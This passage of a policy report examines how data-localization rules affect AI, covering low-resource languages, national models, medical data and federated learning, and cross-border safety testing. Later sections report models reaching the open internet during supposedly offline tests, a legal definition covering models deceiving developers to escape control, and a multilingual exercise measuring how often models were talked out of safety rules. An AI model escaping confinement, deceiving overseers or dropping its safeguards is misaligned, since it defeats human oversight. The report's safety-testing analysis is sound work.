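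Localization can still keep foreign developers from using digital material that was never public, such as calls to a phone company, school essays or conversations with a chatbot. No one has published an estimate of how much of this material exists in any low-resource language, or of how much a foreign developer would use if localization rules allowed it. Even then, privacy law and the holder's own interests might prevent developers from getting it.

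A strict law does more immediate harm when it limits a clinic to open-weight models it can run itself. In German the clinic would lose nothing, since Gemma 4 31B, which fits on a single powerful computer, scores as well as the frontier models. In Kinyarwanda the score would drop from about 0.66 to 0.47, and in Quechua from about 0.64 to 0.23, a level at which most of the meaning is lost. DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro reaches 0.50 in Kinyarwanda and 0.46 in Quechua, but few clinics could afford the hardware. The law does the most harm in the languages with the least text, even if it keeps no documents out of training sets.

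### Whether national models do better at home

Governments and local companies have built their own models partly to close these gaps. Most of them adapt a foreign model.

| Model | Starting point | What its developers added or used |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 (Singapore) | Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, in one version | More than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text |
| Latam-GPT (led by Chile) | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | Text from institutions across Latin America |
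| Sarvam-M (India) | Mistral Small, 24B | Examples and practice tasks in ten Indian languages |
| BgGPT (Bulgaria) | Google's Gemma 2 | Mostly Bulgarian text |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Trained from scratch | 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not English |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea, by LG) | Trained from scratch | Text in six languages, including Korean |

Adapting an existing model makes sense when text is scarce. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch with continuing to train an existing multilingual one. The existing model performed better until the new one had been trained on between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Of the six languages for which they give a token count, Hindi and Swahili have far too little text to reach that range, even if a developer trains on it several times.

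The case for national models often rests on comparisons with older or smaller models. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) report in *Sovereign Large Language Models* that national models beat global ones on local tests in Brazil and Albania. They also describe a December 2024 study in which BgGPT did very well on Bulgarian school exams, sometimes better than ChatGPT and especially well against models of its own size. These results predate the current frontier models by almost two years. In Albanian translation, a national model has little room to improve on GPT-4o, which already scored 0.90 in Burkert and colleagues' test.

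Newer national models have mostly beaten other open-weight models. In late 2025, AI Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION ranked first on its own Southeast Asian benchmark among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, which excludes every closed frontier model. Apertus translated Romansh, a Swiss language with tens of thousands of speakers, better than Llama 3.3 70B. LG reported in January 2026 that K-EXAONE slightly outperformed Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on average.

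The three models that Apertus and K-EXAONE beat are well behind the frontier. Burkert and colleagues tested all three, but no national models. Across the 29 languages, the three averaged between 0.53 and 0.56, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.5. In Korean, Qwen 3 235B scored 0.72 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.78, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. A national model could beat the first two and still be clearly worse than the best foreign one. South Korea's programme set its developers the goal of reaching 95% of the performance of leading global models.

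India's experience is similar. Sarvam, a start-up the government chose to build a national model, reported that Sarvam-M scored an average of 20% higher than its Mistral base model on Indian-language tests, but about one percentage point lower on an English knowledge test. A close relative of that base model scored 0.48 in Tamil in Burkert and colleagues' test. A 20% gain would raise that to about 0.58, well below Claude Fable 5's 0.77. Sarvam's tests and Burkert and colleagues' test measure different things, so the comparison is only rough. In February 2026 Sarvam released larger models that it had trained from scratch, which may have narrowed the gap.

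Developers seem to get little advantage from their home country, even when they have a lot of local data. Chinese companies have hundreds of millions of users whose conversations their American rivals can't train on. Yet on Chinese translation in the same test, ByteDance had the best score of any Chinese company, 0.87, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0.90. In French, Mistral's best score was 0.91 and OpenAI's was 0.94. These results make a large benefit from protected data unlikely, at least for translation, though differences this small on 50 sentences don't prove that the American models are better. Questions about local law or customs would be a fairer test of what that data adds.

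National models often have another purpose, which is to keep data or the model itself under local control. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, BgGPT's developers stress that it keeps storage and processing in Bulgaria. A Swedish hospital group testing a Nordic model, GPT-SW3, values having complete control over the model. For a hospital limited to models it can run itself, a modest improvement over Gemma or Qwen in the local language is worth having, even if better models exist elsewhere.

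## Medical data, population differences and learning without moving records

Much of the data a language model needs is on the public web, but most of the scans, blood tests and diagnoses a medical model needs are in hospitals' own systems. If data-flow barriers make AI worse for particular populations, the harm should be easiest to see in medicine. Medical models often lose accuracy outside the country where they were trained. But a developer can adapt a model in the patients' own country, and federated learning lets hospitals in several countries train one model without exchanging records.

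### How models do with patients in another country

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained a COVID-19 screening model on patients in Oxford and tested it at four British hospital groups and two hospitals in Vietnam. They measured its AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with COVID-19 than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Versions of the model scored between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain, but the neural network version scored 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi.

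The patients also differed in their illnesses. Both Vietnamese hospitals treat only infectious diseases, and most of the patients in their data had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in the British data. Telling COVID-19 apart from other serious infections is probably harder than picking it out among general admissions. Even models trained from scratch on Vietnamese patients reached only 0.66. Training the British model further on data from patients in Ho Chi Minh City raised its score there to 0.71, recovering a little over half of the loss. A developer could do that training inside Vietnam without exporting any records.

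Models lose less accuracy when they move between similar health systems. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 British volunteers to predict more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC was 0.69 on later British records and, without retraining, 0.67 on the records of 1.9 million Danes, even though the Danish records lacked the weight, smoking and alcohol data it normally uses.

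A model can also do worse at a new hospital in the same country. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, and accuracy fell at the outside hospital in all of them. In one, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly cleared dropped from 94% to 70%, apparently because the new patients were older. Distance appears to add to the problem. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested ten models that lost little accuracy at another British hospital group but did poorly on foreign images.

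*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, reviewing 171 studies of models in clinical use or approved for it. In the country or city where they were developed, the models were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were also more accurate than clinicians for White and Asian patients (82.0% to 78.1%) but only matched them for Black and multiracial patients (79.7% to 79.2%). Neither comparison isolates the effect of a border. The first treats another city in the same country as a new place, and for the second the reviewers often had to infer patients' race from their country. The review covers only studies published by January 2024.

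### Whose records the models learn from

None of the patient groups in Chen and colleagues' review came from a low-income country, while 29% came from China and 19% from the United States. Public medical image collections are similarly uneven. About three-quarters of the datasets in *State of abdominal CT datasets* came from the United States, Canada and Europe, and *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review of 110 MRI collections that found none from low- or middle-income countries. These countries are better represented in eye medicine, where they supplied a quarter of the 192 datasets that researchers used to test commercial products in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. India supplied as many of those datasets as Britain. Ethnic gaps are harder to measure because 84% of the 390 studies in *Gender and racial bias unveiled* did not report patients'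 ethnicity.

Data law does not explain this pattern well. China has some of the strictest data export rules, yet it supplied more patient groups than any other country, largely because Chinese researchers build and test so many models themselves. The rules may still keep Chinese records from foreign developers, but a count of published studies would not show this. Yang and colleagues point out that hospitals in the poorest countries often lack money, technical staff and digital records, so a developer may find little to export even where the law allows it.

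### Special rules for health and genetic data

Health records fall under the general transfer rules of China, the European Union and the United States, and all three have added rules for medicine or genetics.

China regulates "human genetic resources", meaning samples that contain human genes and the genetic data derived from them. Under regulations in force since 2019, foreign organisations and the Chinese entities they control may not collect or store these resources in China or send them abroad. They can work with the resources only through a Chinese partner, usually with government approval. Before the partner gives genetic data to a foreign organisation, it must notify the authorities and give them a backup copy. Some transfers, including those with genome sequences from more than 500 people, also need a security review. The partner must take a real part in the research, have access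 to all of its records and share ownership of any patents.

Rules that took effect in July 2023 narrowed China's controls on genetic data by excluding clinical records, medical images, and data on proteins and metabolism. A foreign company that wants Chinese chest X-rays therefore has to satisfy the general export rules but not the genetic ones.

The United States restricts genetic data by recipient. Its Justice Department rule lets covered persons work with bulk health records under federal security requirements, but prohibits them from accessing bulk genomic data, with exemptions for some clinical trials and federally funded research. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, also barred institutions in China and the other five countries of concern from its controlled-access databases, which hold genomes and other detailed records.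 Researchers elsewhere can still apply to use them.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, is meant to make more records available. Hospitals and other holders will have to supply data for approved purposes, which expressly include training and testing AI. A developer will apply to a national body for a permit and work on the records, with names removed, in a secure computing environment. The developer may take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out. Most of these rules start to apply in March 2029, and those for genomic data two years later.

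The law partly localizes data by requiring the national bodies and their secure environments to keep personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. Applicants from elsewhere qualify only if their country joins the system or gives European researchers comparable access. A foreign company could therefore gain lawful access to far more European records than it has now, but it would have to work with them on European computers.

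### Privacy law and the search for new medicines

Research on drug companies gives the largest estimates of harm from privacy law. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) followed 390 pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, all among the world's biggest research spenders, from 2013 to 2023. It compared research spending by firms based in Europe, Japan and South Korea, before and after each place adopted strict privacy rules, with spending by similar firms elsewhere, mostly American. There was no clear difference until the third year after adoption, when the regulated firms spent 24% less than the benchmark set by the comparison firms. In the fourth year they spent 39% less, with a margin of error that puts the gap between about 20% and 53%.

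The estimated fall was 63% for firms confined to countries with strict laws and 27% for multinationals, and 50% for small and medium-sized firms and 28% for large ones. Koski thinks these gaps arise because multinationals can move data-heavy work abroad and large firms can better afford to comply. That is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups really differ. Makers of food, drinks, cars and general industrial goods, which use little personal data in research, showed no comparable fall.

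The 39% is a shortfall relative to mostly American firms, with small biotechnology companies weighted as heavily as large ones, so it does not mean that European drug research shrank by that much. According to industry figures in the same study, pharmaceutical research spending rose from €27.9 billion in 2010 to €47.0 billion in 2022 in Europe, and from €38.6 billion to €71.5 billion in the United States.

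The pandemic is another possible explanation. South Korea and Japan changed their laws too late to have a fourth year in the data, so the 39% figure covers only European firms in 2022. By then the pandemic had brought a surge of money into American vaccine and biotechnology companies, and a comparison with food and car makers cannot remove the effect of a shock specific to medicine. Koski notes that the drop in 2021 followed the EU court's rejection of the second data agreement with the United States in July 2020. If that judgment caused the drop, transfer rules were responsible, but the pandemic fits the same dates.

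A working paper by Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao studies clinical trials rather than spending, comparing drug companies by how heavily they relied on European trial sites before the GDPR. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* reports that the most reliant companies ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug works, after the law took effect. They also used fewer European sites, and their trials took longer and were less likely to finish. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), companies also formed fewer new partnerships and worked somewhat more with existing partners, and younger firms lost the most.

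Kang and Kao found an immediate effect, whereas Koski found none for about three years. Companies might cancel trials well before their total budgets shrink, but the difference in timing is a reason not to treat either study as confirming the other. Both studies measure the effects of privacy law as a whole, not of its transfer rules alone, and neither measures effects on AI. They are relevant to AI indirectly, because fewer trials in Europe leave fewer detailed records of European patients for later models to learn from. The European Commission has acknowledged part of the problem. In December 2025 it proposed a Biotech Act that would, among other things, clarify the legal ground for using personal data in trials, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Biotech Act Suggests Clarifying Data Protection Rules for Clinical Trials*.

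### How federated learning works

In federated learning, the records stay in each hospital and the model travels. The most common method is federated averaging. Suppose hospitals in London, Pune and Banjul want to predict which patients will develop sepsis, and that their model has a single adjustable number, the weight it gives to a blood marker. (A real model has thousands to billions of such numbers, and the method treats each of them the same way.)

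A coordinating server sends all three hospitals the same starting model, with a weight of 0.40. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, which changes the weight. It then sends the new weight, or the change from the old one, back to the server along with the number of patients it used. The server averages the weights in proportion to those numbers:

new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

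Here n is a hospital's number of patients and w is its weight after local training.

| Hospital | Patients | Weight after local training | Share of all patients | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1,000 | 0.62 | 50% | 0.31 |
| Pune | 600 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Banjul | 400 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.18 |
| Shared model | 2,000 | | | 0.64 |

The server sends the shared model, now with a weight of 0.64, back to the hospitals for another round. They repeat the process until the model stops improving, without any patient's record leaving its hospital.

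### Federated, pooled and single-site training

Federated learning is useful to hospitals if it produces models that perform almost as well as one trained on their pooled records and clearly better than those each hospital could train alone. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, tested this with the records of 22,234 people with HIV at six clinics in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* used a survey of 46,570 people in 27 countries. The scores are AUCs.

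| Prediction | Pooled data | Federated | Each site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of starting HIV treatment | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.747 |
| Death within three years | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.736 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| Cancer linked to AIDS | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| Health outcome in the 27-country survey | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Federated training performed almost as well as pooled training or slightly better. Where it did better, the reason probably has more to do with details of the training than with any advantage in keeping data apart. Training at a single site was not far behind. Jackson and colleagues write that federated models "substantially" outperformed single-site ones, although the gain in their study was only 0.008 to 0.019.

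The average hides large differences between hospitals. The HIV clinic in Haiti, with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing, while those in Mexico and Honduras, with between 283 and 1,424 patients each, gained much more. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) found the same pattern at 21 Brazilian hospitals, where the significant gains were mostly at those with fewer than 500 patients. The gains also depended on the model. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for a simple statistical model, which needs less data.

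*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 studies, found that decentralised methods, mainly federated learning, were more accurate than single-site training in 83% of comparisons. Pooled training was more accurate than decentralised methods in 78%, but the two were level on AUC, with pooling ahead in 51%. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off between "ill" and "healthy", so some of the lost accuracy may come from badly placed cut-offs, which a hospital could adjust using its own patients' data. Where both methods scored at least 0.80, the typical difference was about one percentage point.

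Most of this evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers hold all the records in one place but treat them as if they could not be combined. Jackson and colleagues used this approach. Only 6 of the 68 studies in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* ran across real, separate sites. A simulation can show whether the mathematics works, but not whether 20 hospitals can agree on software, contracts and ways of recording a diagnosis.

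*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a working federated learning system installed at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. The system checks each hospital's ethics approval during training, so a hospital whose approval expires drops out instead of making the whole study unlawful. The researchers measured accuracy only in a simulation, using blood tests from 35,315 people at 25 centres. In that simulation, models from federated training predicted about as well as models trained on pooled data, and significantly better than models each centre trained alone.

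The best-known real-world use of federated learning in medicine involved 71 institutions around the world in 2022. They improved a public model for outlining brain tumours by about 25% on a standard measure of overlap, according to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*. The improvement is measured against the public model they started from, so it does not show how well a model trained on pooled records would have done. In a smaller study, two centres trained a model to outline children's organs before radiotherapy (*Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026)). Each centre's own model did worse on the other's patients, while the federated model stayed accurate on both groups.

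### What goes wrong

Averaging works badly when hospitals' patients are very different. In the example above, the best weight for Banjul's patients may be 0.90, perhaps because they arrive later in the illness, but the shared model gives them 0.64. More rounds will not fix this, because London and Pune pull the average down each time. When Jackson and colleagues made simulated clinics increasingly different from one another, federated models got worse, until for some predictions each clinic would have done better alone. In *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, the averaged model wrongly flagged every Berlin patient whose cancer had not spread. Even the pooled model was barely better than chance there, so averaging was only part of the problem.

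The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which each hospital trains the shared model a little longer on its own patients' data. In the HIV study, this improved both federated methods on three of the four predictions. It also gives a population with unusual needs its own model, if someone there can do the training.

Updates can also reveal the records behind them. A simple model might estimate a patient's risk from a blood marker x, using a weight w and a constant b. If the estimate is wrong by e, standard training changes w in proportion to e × x and b in proportion to e. If a hospital sends an update based on one patient, with e = 0.3 and x = 7.2, the update contains the numbers 2.16 and 0.3. Anyone who sees it can divide the first by the second to get the patient's result, 7.2. An update based on hundreds of patients blends their values and is much harder to reverse, but researchers have reconstructed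 recognisable images from the updates of larger models trained on a few pictures at a time.

Hospitals can encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the total, or add random noise so that no single patient changes the result much. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, especially for small groups of patients. The strongest encryption, which lets the server compute on data it cannot read, can make training about 15 times slower, according to *Putting the I in AML*. Just over half of the cancer-imaging studies used no protection beyond keeping the records where they were.

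Hospitals also need similar computing power. In the radiotherapy study, each pass of training took 168 seconds at one centre and 82 at the other, so if they worked in step, the faster one would be idle about half the time. Large models also strain the network. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* puts each exchange at more than 1 gigabyte for two large eye-scan models and 0.09 gigabytes for a compact one. On a 10-megabit connection, each exchange would take about 13 minutes for the large models and just over one minute for the compact one, and training may need thousands of exchanges.

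The poorest hospitals may still end up exporting their records, even in projects that let others train models locally. A project led by the Chinese University of Hong Kong has brought together more than 100 research groups in over 65 countries to build a model from eye photographs. Institutions with suitable chips train locally and send only model weights. Those without chips or expertise can send the photographs with identifying details removed. A strict localization law would prevent the second group from taking part, and their patients are the most often missing from medical datasets.

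The law is unsettled on whether an update is itself personal data. Under the EDPB's test for trained models, an encrypted total from thousands of patients would probably count as anonymous, while a raw update from a small clinic might not. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. That helps a server operator who sees only totals. American law could be stricter for genomes, because the Justice Department's rule applies even to anonymised bulk data. Hospitals also need a lawful ground and ethics approval for the local training, wherever the updates go.

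### Secure environments and synthetic records

A secure research environment also brings the work to the data, but at a single location. Researchers log in and run programs on records without names, but cannot download the records. Staff check anything the researchers want to take out. Unlike people running a federated study, these researchers can look at the data, which makes it much easier to find mistakes such as two hospitals recording a blood test in different units. Health researchers in Britain already use such environments widely, and the European Health Data Space will require them.

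Secure environments do not always solve the transfer problem. Remote access can count as a transfer, so a researcher in Boston who logs in to an environment in Paris may need a legal basis for doing so even though no data is copied. A model trained inside can leave only if it contains no personal data, so the EDPB's test applies here too. Federated learning between secure environments would combine the advantages of both, but Zhang and colleagues note that federated systems need network connections and new software, which these environments restrict.

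Testing a finished model is simpler, because only the results have to leave the institution that holds the data. Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on British records and then transferred its weights for the Danish test. A brain-tumour competition tested algorithms this way on a larger scale, using data held at 32 institutions in several countries. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that the algorithms worked well on average but failed on some institutions' data.

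Synthetic records describe invented patients whose ages, diagnoses and treatments follow the patterns in real data. Shmatko and colleagues used the model Delphi-2M to generate such histories, then trained a second model only on them. The second model's average AUC on real patients was 0.74, about three percentage points below the original's. The synthetic histories were no more similar to the training records than the histories of real people outside the training set were. A hospital could send synthetic records like these abroad with far less risk than its real ones.

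But synthetic data can only reflect what the generating model has learned. The British volunteers whose data trained Delphi-2M were whiter, richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and its synthetic patients will be too. Rare diseases are especially difficult because a generator may miss them or copy the few real cases so closely that it exposes those patients. Synthetic records can help a developer abroad design and test a system, but they can't make up for a lack of real records from a population.

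### What local control can do for patients

Patients may share more data if they trust whoever controls their records. In 2021 England's health service planned to collect family doctors' records centrally for research and planning, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month. Ministers paused the plan and promised that researchers would see the records only inside a secure environment. Distrust evidently reduces the data available to researchers. But those patients objected to who might use their records and why, and the records were already going to stay in England. A localization law would have reassured them only if foreign access was their main worry.

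The GDPR might also have encouraged people to join clinical trials by protecting their data better. Kang and Kao's finding of fewer trials does not show whether it did, because companies decide how many trials to run. A better test would be to offer similar patients the same study, with their data stored either locally or abroad, and count how many agree to join.

The fairness argument is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, a review of AI research on newborn deaths, reports 21 datasets and 12 publications from Asia, seven datasets and one publication from Africa, and six datasets and 18 publications from Europe. A country that supplies more data than research may reasonably fear that a foreign company will train a product on its patients' data and then sell it at a price its hospitals can't afford.

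Withholding material can change such terms. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories because foreign companies were using shared samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the organization's members agreed on a system in which companies that use the samples provide vaccines, medicines or money in return. Virus samples are not patient records, and the dispute hampered the tracking of a dangerous disease, but the refusal gave Indonesia bargaining power that an open-access policy would not have. China's rules on genetic research set similar terms by guaranteeing the Chinese partner a share of patents.

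Localization is a blunt way to get such terms because it restricts where records go, not who profits from them. A local hospital could still sell a foreign company access to records that stay in the country. A contract or licence can set conditions directly, as Te Hiku Media does for Māori recordings, though a hospital in a poor country may need legal backing to negotiate with a large company.

Federated learning does not determine who benefits either. The clinic in Haiti supplied about 60% of the patients in the HIV study but got almost no improvement in accuracy from taking part. In a similar commercial project, the clinic could keep all its records on site and still give away much of their value, unless its contract gave it a share in the finished model.

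## What safety cooperation needs to send across borders

Governments can do most of their joint work on AI safety without exchanging personal records, just as hospitals can train a shared model without exchanging patients' records. For example, a tester in London who wants to know whether an American model will help with a crime needs access to the model and a set of questions. Data law becomes the main obstacle only when testers want to see how real people have used a model.

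| What crosses the border | Personal data in it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | None | The developer's consent, then export control |
| Test questions | Rarely any | Secrecy, because leaked questions lose their value and some are dangerous |
| A model's answers in tests | Occasionally | Trade secrecy and hazardous content |
| Incident reports | A little, usually removable | Trade secrecy and confidentiality rules |
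| User logs | Nearly always | Data law |
| Threat information | Sometimes | Political distrust and national security rules |

A developer can give a foreign tester remote access to a model without sending the weights abroad. The developer can also refuse, and its government can block access, as the American order on Anthropic's models did in June 2026. Testers don't need permission from either to test an open-weight model, which is why British and American officials could test Moonshot's Kimi K3.

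Testers keep their questions private because a model that has seen them in training will score well without being any safer. Some question sets on weapons or hacking would also help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding such question sets, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

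Threat information includes newly discovered software flaws and the methods of hacking groups. The largest American developers agreed in 2025 to share some of it through their industry body. Since September 2021, Chinese law has barred people from giving details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese tester whose AI model found a flaw in an American router could therefore report it to the manufacturer but not to a foreign safety institute.

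User logs are subject to every transfer rule described so far, from Chinese security assessments to the American limits on bulk data. A company can avoid most of these rules by searching its own logs and sending only the findings abroad. Anthropic searched its records this way after discovering that its models had reached the open internet during supposedly offline security tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. The weakness is that outsiders must either trust the company's search or inspect the records themselves.

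### A network of ten, without China

Ten governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

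The new name, which drops the word "safety", describes the work fairly well. The network develops methods for testing AI and has no power to inspect a model or order a developer to change it. It completed its first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators, at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep usable logs. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

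National interests remain part of the arrangement. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

China has never been a member of the network. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. That July, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Political distrust is probably why China has been absent from the network's joint tests. Data law does not explain the absence, because the tests have used models and questions that a researcher in Beijing could also download.

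### The joint tests

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean officials each ran three public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, including one that covers 14 languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that they met weekly to compare their choices and were more interested in learning to work together than in the scores. South Korea's AISI says the exercise showed that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

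The second exercise tested safety in different languages. Singapore led it, and every member except the United States took part (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The institutes took the prompts from public datasets and translated them, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts in every language through the two models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then read the answers in their own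 languages, and their judgments overrode the third model's.

On average, human readers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. (The write-up does not identify which model was which.) Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15%. Mandarin and Japanese also fell behind English, although neither is short of training text.

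Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their rules, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave an acceptable answer to such attempts only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other, because the models tended to open with a warning and then supply the information anyway.

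These results are a poor guide to current models because both models tested date from 2024. Singapore AISI had already described what appears to be the same exercise by February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The write-up also lists both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma, but the open-weight Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, so it is unclear which Mistral model the institutes tested. They ran the tests only once in most languages.

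In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also said safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training text or when a prompt mixes languages. One of its examples is the Singapore-led exercise, so its statement is only partly independent confirmation.

The best models have become much better at translating rare languages, which could ease or worsen the problem. A model that understands a request in Telugu is better able to recognise when it is harmful. In the joint test, however, some Telugu answers were gibberish and therefore accidentally harmless. A newer model with the same weak safeguards could give a harmful answer that someone could use.

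### Why a machine translator is not enough

Having a model grade the answers would be much cheaper than employing people in every country, but it is risky. In the joint test, the model judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the overall safety gap the institutes were trying to measure. Most often, the judge passed an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, so a fully automated test would probably make models look safer than they are.

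Readers also need to know how people refuse things in their own language. Answers in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi often avoided a blunt "no", which would sound rude, and steered the user towards something legal. Someone looking for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals.

The Cantonese test, which Canada's institute handled, shows how much testing depends on place. Machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy correction. The translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the graders applied the law and customs familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping the user was legal there.

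Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. Ideally, local people would write them from scratch. A tester in Nairobi, for instance, might want to know whether a model will help write the kinds of mobile-money scam messages that Kenyans receive. Phone companies, banks and the police hold the best examples, but privacy or banking law may stop them from sending these abroad. Kenya's institute could still study the messages at home, write fictional prompts based on them and send only the prompts to its partners.

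This arrangement lets safety testing work across strict data borders, but each side needs an institute with skilled staff, and most countries don't have one. A government without one can either let foreign testers see its citizens' data or rely on translated tests that miss local dangers. The institutes had only a few readers for each of the ten languages, even those spoken by tens of millions of people.

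### Reporting incidents to governments

After a model causes harm, investigators in several countries may need to know what happened. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

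California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The two laws treat foreign governments differently. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it. The Californian act allows officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Foreign officials can at least read the anonymised annual summaries that the emergency services office must produce from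 January 2027. These limits mostly protect trade secrets, security and companies' willingness to report candidly, and none of them depends on where the data are stored.

The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 could make incident reports from different countries easier to compare. It lists 29 pieces of information, such as the kind of harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing, and makes seven mandatory. But governments can choose whether to adopt the format, and it neither obliges companies to report nor creates a channel for confidential details.

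Even perfect sharing would miss events that fall outside the legal definitions of an incident. The European definition depends mainly on actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. A failed attack on someone other than the developer might meet neither definition.

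### A British test of an American model

Such an attack occurred in Britain in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science ministry, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on two networks, for a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off so the test would measure the models' full ability.

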